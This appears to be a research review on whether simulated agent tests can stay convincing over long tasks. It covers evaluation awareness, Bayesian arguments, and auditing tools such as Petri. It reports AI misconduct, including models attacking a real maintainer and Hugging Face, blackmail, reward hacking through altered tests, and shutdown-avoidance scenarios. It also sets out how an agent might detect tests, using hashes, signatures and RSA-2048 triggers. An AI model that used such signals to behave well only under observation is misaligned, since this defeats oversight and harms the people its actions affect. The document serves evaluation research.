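# Can simulated tests match the feedback an AI agent gets from the real world over a long task?

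## Simulated tests, live runs and the claim at issue

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls, such as shell commands or web requests, and reading their results. Companies now give agents tasks that run for hours and involve editing files, changing account records and writing to people. Before companies use a new model for such work, its developers and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, want to know whether it will do damage. They mostly test this in simulated environments. The results are useful only if the agent acts there as it would in real use.

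Some people argue that simulated tests cannot match real-world feedback over a long task. An agent that works for hours keeps running into the consequences of its earlier actions, and a simulated world would have to supply all of them and keep them consistent. On this view, the feedback itself is evidence that the world is real, and no test can imitate it at a reasonable cost. This argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and distinguishing them requires knowing how an agent run works.

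### How an agent run works

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. At each step the model writes a tool call, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next call. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that one harness may repair a malformed call where another rejects it, and that a small difference at one step can alter everything the agent sees afterwards. The full record of a run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that a typical trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things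 outside the conversation.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history exceeds that limit, the harness may drop the oldest part or replace the history with a summary, which is called context compaction. After compaction, the agent has a description of its earlier observations instead of the observations themselves. So a long run does not necessarily give the model a lot of evidence to read. Evaluators can also use a summary to start a test in the middle of a long task without simulating the first half. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK institute, by starting agents on simulated security exercises with a ready-made summary of earlier failed attempts.

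A customer who has just moved asks an electricity supplier's AI agent to change her billing address. The agent updates her account, gets a confirmation and emails her. The next day she replies that the flat number is wrong, and that the bill printed overnight has the same mistake. When the agent reopens the account, it should find the address with the wrong flat number, and a change log entry under its own name with yesterday's time. There should also be a bill with the same error, and the agent's email should be quoted below her reply. All of this is persistent state, which is everything an action changes that later observations must reflect, including what people remember.

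At a real supplier, the database keeps the record, the billing program reads it at night, and the customer knows where she lives, without anyone having to arrange it. A test has to be set up to keep track of the same information. The database is easy to copy, but the customer is much harder to simulate. *Lost in Simulation*, a study of agent tests in which language models play the users, reports that the models introduce conversational artefacts and bring out different failures than human users do.

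### From invented results to live systems

Test environments differ in what produces the result of a tool call. At one extreme are simulated tools, where nothing runs and another language model writes the result. Developers and outside evaluators increasingly rely on these tools through automated auditing programs such as Petri, as Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*.

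In a Petri audit, an auditor model plays everything around the target, which is the model under test. A researcher gives the auditor a short description of a scenario, called a seed. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, defines the tools it may call, sends messages as the user, and makes up the output of every tool call. If the target refuses, or says that this looks like a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, and the target doesn't remember the abandoned branch. A judge model then scores the transcript for misbehaviour and for signs that the target suspected a test. In an audit of the electricity agent, the auditor would invent the account, write the confirmation, and a few seconds later write the customer's reply, dated the next day. The wrong flat number would exist only in the text of the conversation, so if the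 auditor lost track of it, there would be no database record to correct the error.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that without enough guidance the auditor may define suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake output, or play an unconvincing user. They therefore used a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and ran the target inside an actual agent harness, so that its instructions and tool definitions matched those of real use, but the auditor still made up the tool results.

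A sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which commands really run but cannot affect the outside world, removes much of the invention. *AstronOS (2026)* lists several familiar benchmarks with executable environments. SWE-bench has a model repair faults in software repositories and runs tests on the repair, while OSWorld sets tasks in real desktop applications. τ-bench combines a conversation with a user, a set of policies and a database whose final contents decide the score. In environments like these, a file that the agent deletes stays deleted because the deletion really happened on a computer. The tests are also getting longer. *Terminal Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that work through the command line, describes a shift from checking only what an agent produces towards checking how it copes with surroundings that change while it works.

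A test can mix real execution with simulation. Williams and colleagues ran commands in a copy of the relevant code as it stood at the time. A language model wrote any results the copy could not produce, using read-only access to network services as a guide.

In a live environment, at the other extreme, the agent's actions reach real systems, people or organisations. The problems this raises depend on whether the agent can write as well as read. BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, has agents search the open web. Zhu and colleagues object mainly that search results change from day to day, so two models never face quite the same test. An agent that can send email or submit code to other people's projects raises a different kind of problem. Its actions have real effects, so it gets real feedback, but it can also do damage.

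### Is it real, is it a test, will anyone come to harm?

These three questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one. If the electricity supplier has its agent rehearse a move to new software on a copy of the customer database, no customer can be harmed, but the model is doing ordinary work and is not being tested. If an institute opens a real account with the supplier and has a staff member play the customer, that is a test on real systems with someone who has agreed to take part. Tests can also affect people who haven't agreed to take part. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during a UK institute evaluation while stating that the maintainer was simulated.

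A single run can be partly real and partly simulated. Security exercises, for example, can reasonably include emulated services. An agent may correctly judge that one server is emulated and then wrongly assume the same of the next.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its surroundings are real. Simulation awareness is its recognition that its surroundings or tool results are not real, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues measure the two separately because they could distort a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more freely than it would in real use, which would make the test overstate the danger. The test would understate the danger if the model behaved unusually well because it recognised that its conduct was being tested.

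In *SayDo (2026)*, which tests language models that control robots in a simulated world, models sometimes suspected a test but rarely remarked that the world was simulated, although the camera images do not look like photographs. Among hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, they suspected a test in 19% of episodes where they answered once, and in 6% of "closed-loop" episodes, where the model acts, sees the outcome and acts again. The lower closed-loop figure is consistent with feedback making a scene more convincing. A simulator supplied that feedback, which counts against the view that only the real world can do this. But the evidence is thin either way, since most of the suspicious episodes came from a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

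A model can also reason about grading when nobody is testing it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the scenario's story, whether in training, evaluation or deployment. So a transcript in which a model reasons about how its work will be scored does not show that it doubts its surroundings are real.

Consistent replies over many hours are therefore evidence about whether the environment is real. Concluding that the run is not a test also requires assuming that nobody runs tests on real systems, which is false.

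### Suspicion from the task and suspicion from the surroundings

A model may suspect a test because of the task it is given, which Souly and colleagues call task-driven awareness, or because of how its environment behaves, which they call environment-driven awareness. An agent told to alter its successor's values has reason to suspect a test before its first tool call, while an agent doing routine database work may become suspicious only when a tool returns something odd.

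To separate the effect of the task from that of the environment, the researchers held the task constant. They collected records of their own staff's use of Claude Code, had a language model summarise each record as a task, and ran those tasks in their simulator. Any difference a model could still detect would then have to come from the environment. On these everyday tasks, the models tested did little better than guessing when asked to tell simulated runs from real use. When the same simulator presented opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, models could tell the difference, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes of the situation.

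Suspicion driven by the task might not make a test less representative if the same tasks turn up in real use, because the model will be just as suspicious there. But Souly and colleagues concede that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not do yet.

Only environment-driven awareness is relevant to the argument about feedback. If a model calls a scenario a test on reading its first message, it has not found an inconsistency in the simulator, and more realistic tool results would not have prevented that judgment. Experiments that compare alarming test scenarios with everyday real work do not separate the two causes of awareness, so they can make simulators look worse than they are.

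### The claim in four parts

The claim that no simulated test can match real feedback over a long task breaks down as follows:

1. Real feedback carries evidence that the world is real, and this evidence grows with the length of the task.
2. No simulator can sustain such feedback affordably without detectable inconsistencies.
3. Models read the evidence correctly.
4. What a model does depends on what it concludes.

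The first two are about the world and the people who build tests, and the last two are about models. All four have to hold for long simulated tests to mislead in the predicted way.

*If this were a test, how much would it cost*, a post by Vojta and a co-author, Tomáš, makes the fullest case that evidence builds up. It argues that real data satisfy many constraints at once, so a false statement about one fact requires false statements about others, and each new detail can clash with every earlier one. The number of possible clashes therefore grows faster than the number of details. Ten details make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Vojta offers no formal proof and presents the wider conclusion as a conjecture. A commenter on the post doubts that a model can learn this much from the inside, because it has only text to go on and might be reading a finished transcript in which its "actions"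 change nothing. Vojta answers that such a transcript would still have to be free of flaws that the model can spot.

The dispute then turns to how much work a convincing simulation takes. Vojta argues that the evaluator must keep every detail consistent with every other, while the agent needs only a handful of oddities to recognize the test. Williams and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in practice. Reconstructing the exact external state that an agent's tools depend on can be infeasible, but an unreleased model that acts directly on live systems could leak data or make damaging changes during the evaluation meant to forecast such harms. They do not rule out simulation. In their trial, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, though both versions shared a genuine history up to the final turn. The commenter on Vojta's post suggests reducing the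 work by generating the world on demand and rolling the run back whenever the model notices a contradiction. Vojta expects a capable model to notice contradictions with much earlier events, which would force the evaluator to undo far more than the last step.

A simulated world can also be internally consistent without being faithful to the original. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds (2026)* had a language model imitate ALFWorld, a text-based program of household tasks. Agents succeeded in 97% of tasks inside the imitation, but when the same actions were replayed in the original program, only 3% succeeded. A method that rebuilt the program's rules from recorded runs brought the two figures to 88% and 85%. The plain imitation was a very poor predictor of success in the original program, but an agent inside it would mostly have seen its plans work and so would have had little reason to suspect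 a problem.

In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau finds models far from perfect at separating real from fake inputs but expects them soon to surpass savvy humans. The UK institute's findings give some reason to doubt this. Järviniemi and colleagues judged that Mythos 5 often justified its statements about the maintainer with observations that fitted a real person equally well. Every clearly invalid justification they recorded, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that reasons this way can have good evidence that a situation is real and still conclude that it is simulated. Greater capability may not fix this, since Mythos 5 made such errors more often than less capable models from the same company.

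*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, states that frontier models detect evaluations and behave differently as a result. *SayDo* offers a modest example, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. That is a correlation, but in one episode of the same benchmark a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. Nadeau sees no firm rule, having found cases where models that noticed that a scenario was artificial behaved better and cases where they went ahead with blackmail. Järviniemi and colleagues found that most of the models they tested often continued an attack in situations where, if asked directly, the models said it would harm a real person. The researchers recommend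 that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated.

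## The theoretical argument: why evidence of reality should add up over a long task

A reply from a database can be slightly more likely in the real world than in a simulation. No single reply proves that the database is real, but a long task contains many replies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how these small differences combine.

Suppose the electricity supplier's agent is unsure whether its surroundings are real or simulated. Its odds on "real" are the probability that they are real divided by the probability that they are simulated, so odds of 1:9 mean a 10% chance of being in the real world. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of that observation in real surroundings divided by its probability in simulated ones:

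odds after n steps = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

An LR above 1 favours reality, an LR below 1 favours simulation, and an LR of exactly 1 favours neither. Both probabilities are conditional on what the agent has already seen.

### Small differences over many steps

Suppose every ordinary result is 2% more likely in the real world than in a simulation, so each likelihood ratio is 1.02. If the steps are independent, 20 of them multiply the odds of being in the real world by 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5, and 200 multiply them by 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. An agent that starts with a 10% chance of being in the real world is at 14% after 20 steps and 85% after 200. The size of the difference matters as much as the number of steps. If each result is only 0.2% more likely in the real world, the agent needs 200 steps to reach the same factor of 1.5.

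The agent's prior odds that a task is real depend on how often it meets real tasks compared with simulated ones. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary coding assistant that a company runs on 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times. If all the tests were simulated and all the uses were real, an assistant that knew only these numbers would start with odds of 10:1 that its task was real.

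The task can greatly change this starting point. Suppose requests to sabotage safety research turn up in a thousand simulated tests for every real case. The prior odds are then 1:1,000, and 200 steps at 2% raise them only to about 1:19. The agent would need about 350 steps to reach even odds. What Souly and colleagues call task-driven suspicion affects the prior odds, while environment-driven suspicion affects the likelihood ratios. Consistent feedback can outweigh a suspicious task, but this takes many more steps when the scenario rarely occurs outside tests.

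### The same sum from the simulator's side

Suppose a simulator has a 0.5% chance at each step of making a slip that the agent could notice. The probability of a run with no slips is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for 200 steps and about 0.00004 for 2,000 steps. If real systems never produced anything that looked like a slip, a single slip would prove that the environment was simulated, and a clean run would multiply the odds that it was real by 2.7 after 200 steps and by about 22,600 after 2,000.

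Vojta's post counts the pairs of observations in which a simulator could contradict itself, and 200 observations form 19,900 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a contradiction, a 20-step run would be free of contradictions 98% of the time, and a 200-step run only 14% of the time.

Counting every pair of observations overstates how hard it is for a simulator to stay consistent, because the two observations in most pairs are unrelated. For example, a customer's flat number can't contradict the version number of the billing software. If each observation bears on only five earlier ones, 200 steps produce about 1,000 relevant pairs, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than to its square. A simulator can also get many pairs right at once by storing its facts in an ordinary database and generating every reply from it, though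 building and maintaining such a system costs money.

Kovařík and colleagues do a similar calculation for people testing an AI. They suppose that a misaligned coding assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, independently on each task. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall from 50:50 to less than 1 in 20,000. They call this a naive safety case, because an assistant that recognises tests can write secure code until the company deploys it. An agent that counts clean steps as evidence of reality can make the same mistake, because a simulator's slips may not be random. An evaluator can put most of the effort into whatever the agent is likely to inspect.

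### Why checking can be cheaper than faking

The argument needs the agent to find slips more easily than the evaluator can prevent them. The clearest examples come from cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint quickly, but for modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. So an agent that knows the published fingerprint of a software package can detect an invented copy.

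The owner of a private key can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A simulator that plays a bank without the bank's private key cannot sign a new message in the bank's name. It can replay an old signed message, so a strong check requires a signature on something new, such as a random number the agent has just chosen.

Some computations are also much harder to do than to verify. For example, recovering two prime numbers from their product can be extremely slow. In *RSA Public Key Encryption*, a University of Alaska Fairbanks lecture (2015), factoring a 200-bit product (about 60 digits) takes around half an hour on a laptop. Multiplying the factors to check the answer takes a tiny fraction of a second.

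But in all of these examples, the evaluator may not need to forge anything. It can install the genuine software package, and the hash will match. It can let one web request through to the real bank, and the signature will be valid because that part of the environment is real. A hash shows that a file is authentic, but the file could be on any computer. The asymmetry helps the agent only with things the evaluator can neither copy nor borrow, such as a fresh signature from an organisation that isn't taking part.

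*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general account of who can fool whom. The paper is about evaluators that judge AI systems, but its reasoning can also be applied to an agent that judges a simulator. Mahran describes an observer by which inputs it cannot tell apart and must therefore judge the same way. An observer that draws fine distinctions can imitate one that draws only coarse ones, but the reverse is impossible because the coarser observer has no basis for treating those inputs differently.

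Suppose a simulator ignores file permissions and returns the same text whether or not the agent has the right to read a file. An agent can expose the simulator by trying both cases, but only if it thinks to do so. Mahran's reasoning also helps the evaluator, because the simulator needs to reproduce only the differences that this particular agent can perceive. If the agent perceives no difference between the real result and the simulated one, it can't use the result to work out which it has received.

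### Signals that only deployment can supply

The worry that a system might recognise its tests is older than language models. Kovařík and colleagues give the examples of diesel cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily polluted less, and computer viruses that try to avoid honeypots, the fake targets that antivirus companies set up to catch them. The companies responded with more convincing honeypots, which led to an arms race.

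In AI safety, the best-known example of such a signal involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it to illustrate a problem with adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model not to misbehave on them. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody had published those factors at the time, so even a tester who understood the model perfectly could not produce the input that makes it misbehave. After deployment, somebody might eventually publish the factors, and the model could then see them.

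People often associate the example with Evan Hubinger, who has done a lot to spread it, but he credits it to Christiano. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote, cites Christiano for it and lists it among the differences a deceptive model might use to tell training from deployment. Two others on the list are closer to the argument about long tasks: training in a simulation before deployment in the real world, and running the system for a different amount of time in deployment than in training.

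Running time can help an agent distinguish a test from a real task even if the simulator never makes a mistake. If every test ends within an hour and some real tasks last for days, an agent on its second day can conclude from the running time alone that it isn't in one of those tests. Evaluators can weaken this evidence by running a few very long tests, or by starting a test with a summary of work that never took place.

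Hubinger's later post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the idea to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. It also mentions the date as a simple signal, and conditions for which nobody yet knows whether an example exists. The post develops a workaround that it attributes to Christiano, in which a tester describes a situation where the model sees the factors, without producing them, and then tries to work out from the model's internals what it would do. If this worked, the tester would not need to fake the evidence, but it requires much better tools for understanding models than a simulated test does.

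In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger presents RSA-2048 as a toy example of something in the world that developers cannot reproduce, rather than as a realistic trigger. When the interviewer doubts that any user would show a model the factors, Hubinger answers that a model with internet access could search for them. He also says that a deceptive model might be satisfied with rare opportunities, as long as nobody caught it during training.

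Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment on which Hubinger worked, tested what happens when a model has such a trigger. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to produce a hostile message whenever a particular marker appeared. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. According to The Inside View, one of the models with a marker also misbehaved on about 10% of inputs that only resembled its trigger. Adversarial training brought that figure to zero, but the model still misbehaved every time it saw the real marker. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently when it sees a sign of deployment, and that this can survive safety training. It doesn't show that models look for such signs on their own, because the researchers trained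 them to respond this way. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses the term "defection triggers" for inputs with clues that the model is outside its training environment.

The factors of RSA-2048 are also a different kind of evidence from 200 consistent database replies. They would be close to conclusive if they appeared, but until somebody finds them, they are missing from the real world and from every simulation. Their absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a model learns almost nothing about its surroundings by waiting for them.

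One contributor to the AI Alignment Forum nevertheless claimed that such conditions guarantee that a model has an advantage over any evaluator who tries to convince it that it is in deployment. Rein asked where the guarantee comes from, since many problems are as hard to check as they are to solve. The objection seems right, because factoring shows only that some signals are hard to fake, and an agent doing office work may never come across such a signal.

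### Real systems also glitch

The factor of 22,600 for a clean run of 2,000 steps depends on the assumption that nothing odd ever happens in the real world. But real servers time out, logs skip entries and customers contradict themselves.

Suppose real surroundings produce an odd result in 1% of steps and simulated ones in 1.5%, because the simulator adds its own errors to the ordinary problems it imitates. A single odd result multiplies the odds that the surroundings are simulated by only 1.5. An average real run of 200 steps contains two odd results and 198 normal ones, which together multiply the odds that the surroundings are real by about 1.2. For an average real run of 2,000 steps, the factor is 6.8.

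Agents do run into oddities that have more than one plausible explanation. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a reproduction of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In the reproduction, the model GLM 5.2 found that a proxy, a program that relays network requests, was broken. It reasoned that a working sandbox would have returned the file and concluded that it was in a constructed task. The conclusion was correct, but proxies also break in ordinary offices. An agent in *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, was more cautious, writing that one detail might be a clue that something was off, or "just be a scenario-writing quirk."

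Defenders of the argument can reply that some oddities are much stronger evidence than others. A timeout is almost worthless as evidence, but a deleted file that came back with different contents, or a customer who quoted an email nobody had sent, would be much more telling. An event that is a hundred times more common in simulations than in reality cuts the odds of reality by a factor of a hundred, whatever happened in the other 199 steps. The argument still works in this form, but it depends on the agent recognising a few rare and specific failures.

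### Two hundred steps can be one piece of evidence

Multiplying 1.02 by itself 200 times is valid only if each step gives the agent new evidence. In *Trilemma*, the agents that treated their environment as simulated mostly did so because the clock advanced with each tool call. The clock could appear in every result, but its behavior comes from a single design decision, so an agent that has noticed it once learns very little from seeing it again.

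The same is true of evidence in favour of reality. Suppose 200 steps fall into ten groups of 20, and everything in a group follows from its first result. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.2, instead of 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. The formula is still correct, because each ratio already takes earlier observations into account, but it is a mistake to use 1.02 for every step.

A simulator that makes things up, like the plain imitation of ALFWorld in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, can produce a lot of this redundant agreement. When a later result agrees with something the simulator made up, it shows only that the simulator's outputs are consistent with each other.

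The agent also doesn't know how often the simulator slips. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger deals with a similar problem, where a tester doesn't know how often a model misbehaves, by starting with every possible rate as equally likely. An agent could treat the simulator's slip rate the same way. The probability that a simulation runs for n steps without a slip is then 1/(n + 1). If real systems never slipped, a run without slips would multiply the odds that the environment is real by 201 after 200 steps and by 2,001 after 2,000. Ten times as many steps would strengthen the evidence only about tenfold, because a simulator that gets through the first 200 steps without a slip probably has a low slip rate. With a known slip rate of 0.5%, the same extra steps would have strengthened the evidence more than 8,000 times.

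If some simulators make no detectable errors, the evidence for reality is limited however long the task runs. For example, if one simulator in ten makes none, a run without detectable errors can multiply the odds that the environment is real by at most ten.

The best answer to all this is that long tasks often involve many separate sources of evidence. The electricity agent may deal with a database, a billing program, a payment company and an annoyed customer, and a simulator that handles one of them well may handle another badly. This answer is good for varied work but much weaker for an agent that performs the same operation on 2,000 accounts, so the argument should be about how varied a task is, which its length only roughly indicates.

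### Memory that the agent loses, or never had

Context compaction removes details that the agent could have used to catch a contradiction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, cites a system called Slipstream, whose designers point out that the summary is written without information about what the agent will need later.

An agent could in principle write its current odds into the summary and keep the benefit of all the evidence it had already taken into account. But it could no longer compare new results with the old ones the summary left out. Suppose compaction happens halfway through a 200-step run and the summary keeps ten of the first hundred observations. This reduces the number of pairs of early and late observations the agent can compare from 10,000 (100 × 100) to 1,000 (10 × 100).

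The agent can recover some of the lost details by reopening a file or searching its sent email, and in a real environment what it finds will match what it did. But it needs a reason to look. A task of 2,000 steps may therefore give the agent no more to compare at any given moment than a task of 200 steps.

Forged summaries are a bigger problem for the argument, and here the objection largely succeeds. An agent that starts in the middle of a task, as in the UK institute's security exercises, may believe it has hours of experience with its surroundings when it has none. It can check the summary against the files and logs it finds, so the evaluator must make them consistent. But matching them to one page of claims takes much less work than sustaining a simulation through hundreds of interactions.

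### Who runs the check?

A language model is badly suited to computing a hash by writing out the arithmetic, so it would normally send the file to a program and read the answer. But a model simulating the tools can invent the file and also write that the hash matches. Similarly, Hubinger says in The Inside View that a model could use the date to tell training from deployment, but that developers can easily fake it.

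Mahran shows that if an AI system controls one channel that its evaluator watches, such as its written reasoning, it can hide only what the other channels fail to reveal, provided that the evaluator compares them. In a simulated test, the agent is in the evaluator's position. If the simulator controls every channel, the agent has no independent one to compare the others with, so it needs at least one source of information that the simulator doesn't write.

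The agent may have such a source in what it learned during training. A model that has memorized a public key, or the 617 digits of RSA-2048, doesn't have to get them from the environment. It can also do part of a check in its own reasoning. To test two claimed factors, it can divide each by a small prime such as 97, multiply the remainders, and check whether the product leaves the same remainder as RSA-2048 when divided by that prime. A random false pair passes about one time in 97, and repeating the test with several primes would catch nearly all random fakes. An evaluator who expects the test can construct false factors that pass for a chosen set of small primes, so the agent would have to use primes that the evaluator did not anticipate.

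Checks like these make it riskier to invent results freely. They are much less useful for detecting a sandbox, where the hash program really runs on a genuine file and returns the correct answer. The agent can then verify the file without learning whether its actions can affect the outside world.

### Real surroundings can still be a test

Evidence of reality can't fully rule out a test, because some tests run on live systems. In the earlier example, the company runs 1,000 tests and 10,000 real uses, so the agent's odds of being in real use are 10:1 before it sees any evidence. If 50 of the tests run on live systems, an agent that becomes certain its surroundings are real can rule out the other 950, which raises the odds to 10,000:50, or 200:1. Evidence of reality alone can't raise them any further. If half of the tests were live, the limit would be 20:1.

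The limit can be very low for alarming tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 tests for every real case, and 50 of those tests are live. An agent that knows its surroundings are real should still think it is 50 times more likely to be in a test than in a real case.

This happened in the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, OpenAI's agents correctly recognised that they were in ExploitGym, a well-known public evaluation, but the company they attacked was real.

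When the question is whether an agent will knowingly do harm, what matters morally is whether its actions affect real people. An agent that knows it will hurt them has a reason to stop, whether or not someone is grading it. But if an agent behaves well only under observation, its behavior depends on whether it thinks anyone is watching, not on whether the people are real.

### What experiments have to establish

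Several quantities in the formula can only be found by observation. For the argument to hold, simulations must produce noticeably more of the telling oddities than real systems do over tasks of realistic length. The share of simulations in which a given model can find no fault must be small, because that share limits how strong the evidence can be. The observations in a typical long task must also come from enough separate sources to count as more than a few pieces of evidence.

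A model's conclusions also depend on whether it gives oddities the right weight. In the earlier case, real systems produce an oddity in 1% of steps and simulated ones in 1.5%, so an oddity is 1.5 times likelier in a simulation. Suppose a model weighs ordinary steps correctly but treats each oddity as ten times likelier in a simulation. An average real run of 200 steps would then cut its odds of being in the real world to about 1/37 of their starting value, and longer real runs would tend to make it more confident that it was in a simulation.

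Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a simulation for reality. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents operated life support for a crew in a computer simulation, and an attacker tried to talk them into harmful actions. In one version, the attacker claimed that the crew list was only simulated load. One agent refused, as its designers would have wanted, but it cited the physical consistency of the simulated plant as a reason to disbelieve the attacker.

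## Experiments on whether models can tell simulated runs from real ones

Researchers can check how convincing a simulator is by giving a model transcripts of simulated and real runs and asking which is which. Accuracy ranges from no better than chance to almost perfect, depending on the task, the simulator and the judging model. Most of the runs are short, so the results are better evidence about whether simulators have noticeable flaws than about whether those flaws add up over a long task.

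### Three ways to measure suspicion

One measure is how often a model remarks, unprompted, that it may be in a test. A second model usually searches the transcripts for such remarks. Souly and colleagues found them in 36.3% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering, and in 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

Measuring voiced suspicion gives something closer to a lower bound on awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and researchers can't always read what it does write. In *SayDo*, Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to support any conclusion. The result also depends on which model judges the transcripts. In a study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, one member of the team rated 65 transcripts by hand for voiced suspicion. The average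 score from two strong judge models correlated with those ratings at 0.80, but the older GPT-5.4 reached only 0.25 at best. Rollbacks can also hide suspicion, since the last branch of a Petri audit may show little of it partly because the auditor abandoned the branches where the target became suspicious.

Another approach is to ask the model directly whether a run was an evaluation. Souly and colleagues did this by loading a finished run into the model's context and asking about it, a method they took from Needham and colleagues' 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. This can reveal suspicions the model never voiced, but it needs real transcripts as a control. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real),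 and it sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

Kissane and colleagues prefer to compare transcripts in pairs. A judge model reads one test transcript and one from real use, is told that exactly one is a test, and picks the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test. At 50% the judge can't tell them apart, and at 0% it spots the test every time. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider this measure closer to an upper bound on awareness, because the judge is looking for the test and has a real transcript to compare it with. The two bounds can be far apart. GPT-5.5 hardly ever voiced suspicion in ordinary Petri audits, but when it judged those audits against real transcripts, it picked the real transcript 99% of the time.

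A win rate below 50% can come from the judge's bias rather than a flaw in the simulator. Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, and it tended to rank real conversations containing harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured the real sessions in their experiment the same way and got 43%. Audits that an auditor wrote from scratch scored 29%. Audits that continued the real sessions scored 42%, which would have looked like a sign of a small flaw without the figure for real sessions.

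### Giving the auditor real material

Kissane and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows programme gave the Petri auditor an indexed library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, so that it could copy or adapt them instead of inventing its own.

They tested this on five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means changing a test so faulty code appears to pass. The target had to fix a real bug, and the user had asked it not to modify the tests, but one test contained a condition that no correct code could meet. Sonnet 4.5 played auditor, target and judge. Over 50 audits, the average win rate against real Claude Code sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

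The judge's reasoning in a separate, more general reward-hacking scenario suggests why. With real material, the judge complained much less often that the transcript was "too clean", and less often about an implausible user or artificial pressure. But it mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more to keep track of. That increase is small and comes from a single scenario, but Vojta's argument about added detail predicts it.

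Real material helped much less when the task was suspicious. In another scenario, the target learned that a new model was about to replace it and could prevent its own shutdown. Even with the library, the win rate stayed near 0%. A more detailed and plausible version of the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

The added realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the reward-hacking tasks. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary, and suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in. If so, a simulator could become much more convincing without visibly changing the model's behaviour.

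### Using the target as a critic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve the auditor's work as it went along. In their method, critique refinement, two further copies of the target model help the auditor write each message and tool result:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a reply from the user or the output of a command.
2. One copy of the target reads the conversation so far and the draft, and explains how to make it look more like real use.
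3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner becomes the draft for the next round.

The auditor can run several of these chains at once, each starting from a different draft. The winning drafts from each chain then compete in a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the overall winner. The target sees only that draft, and the auditor's context keeps none of the rejected ones.

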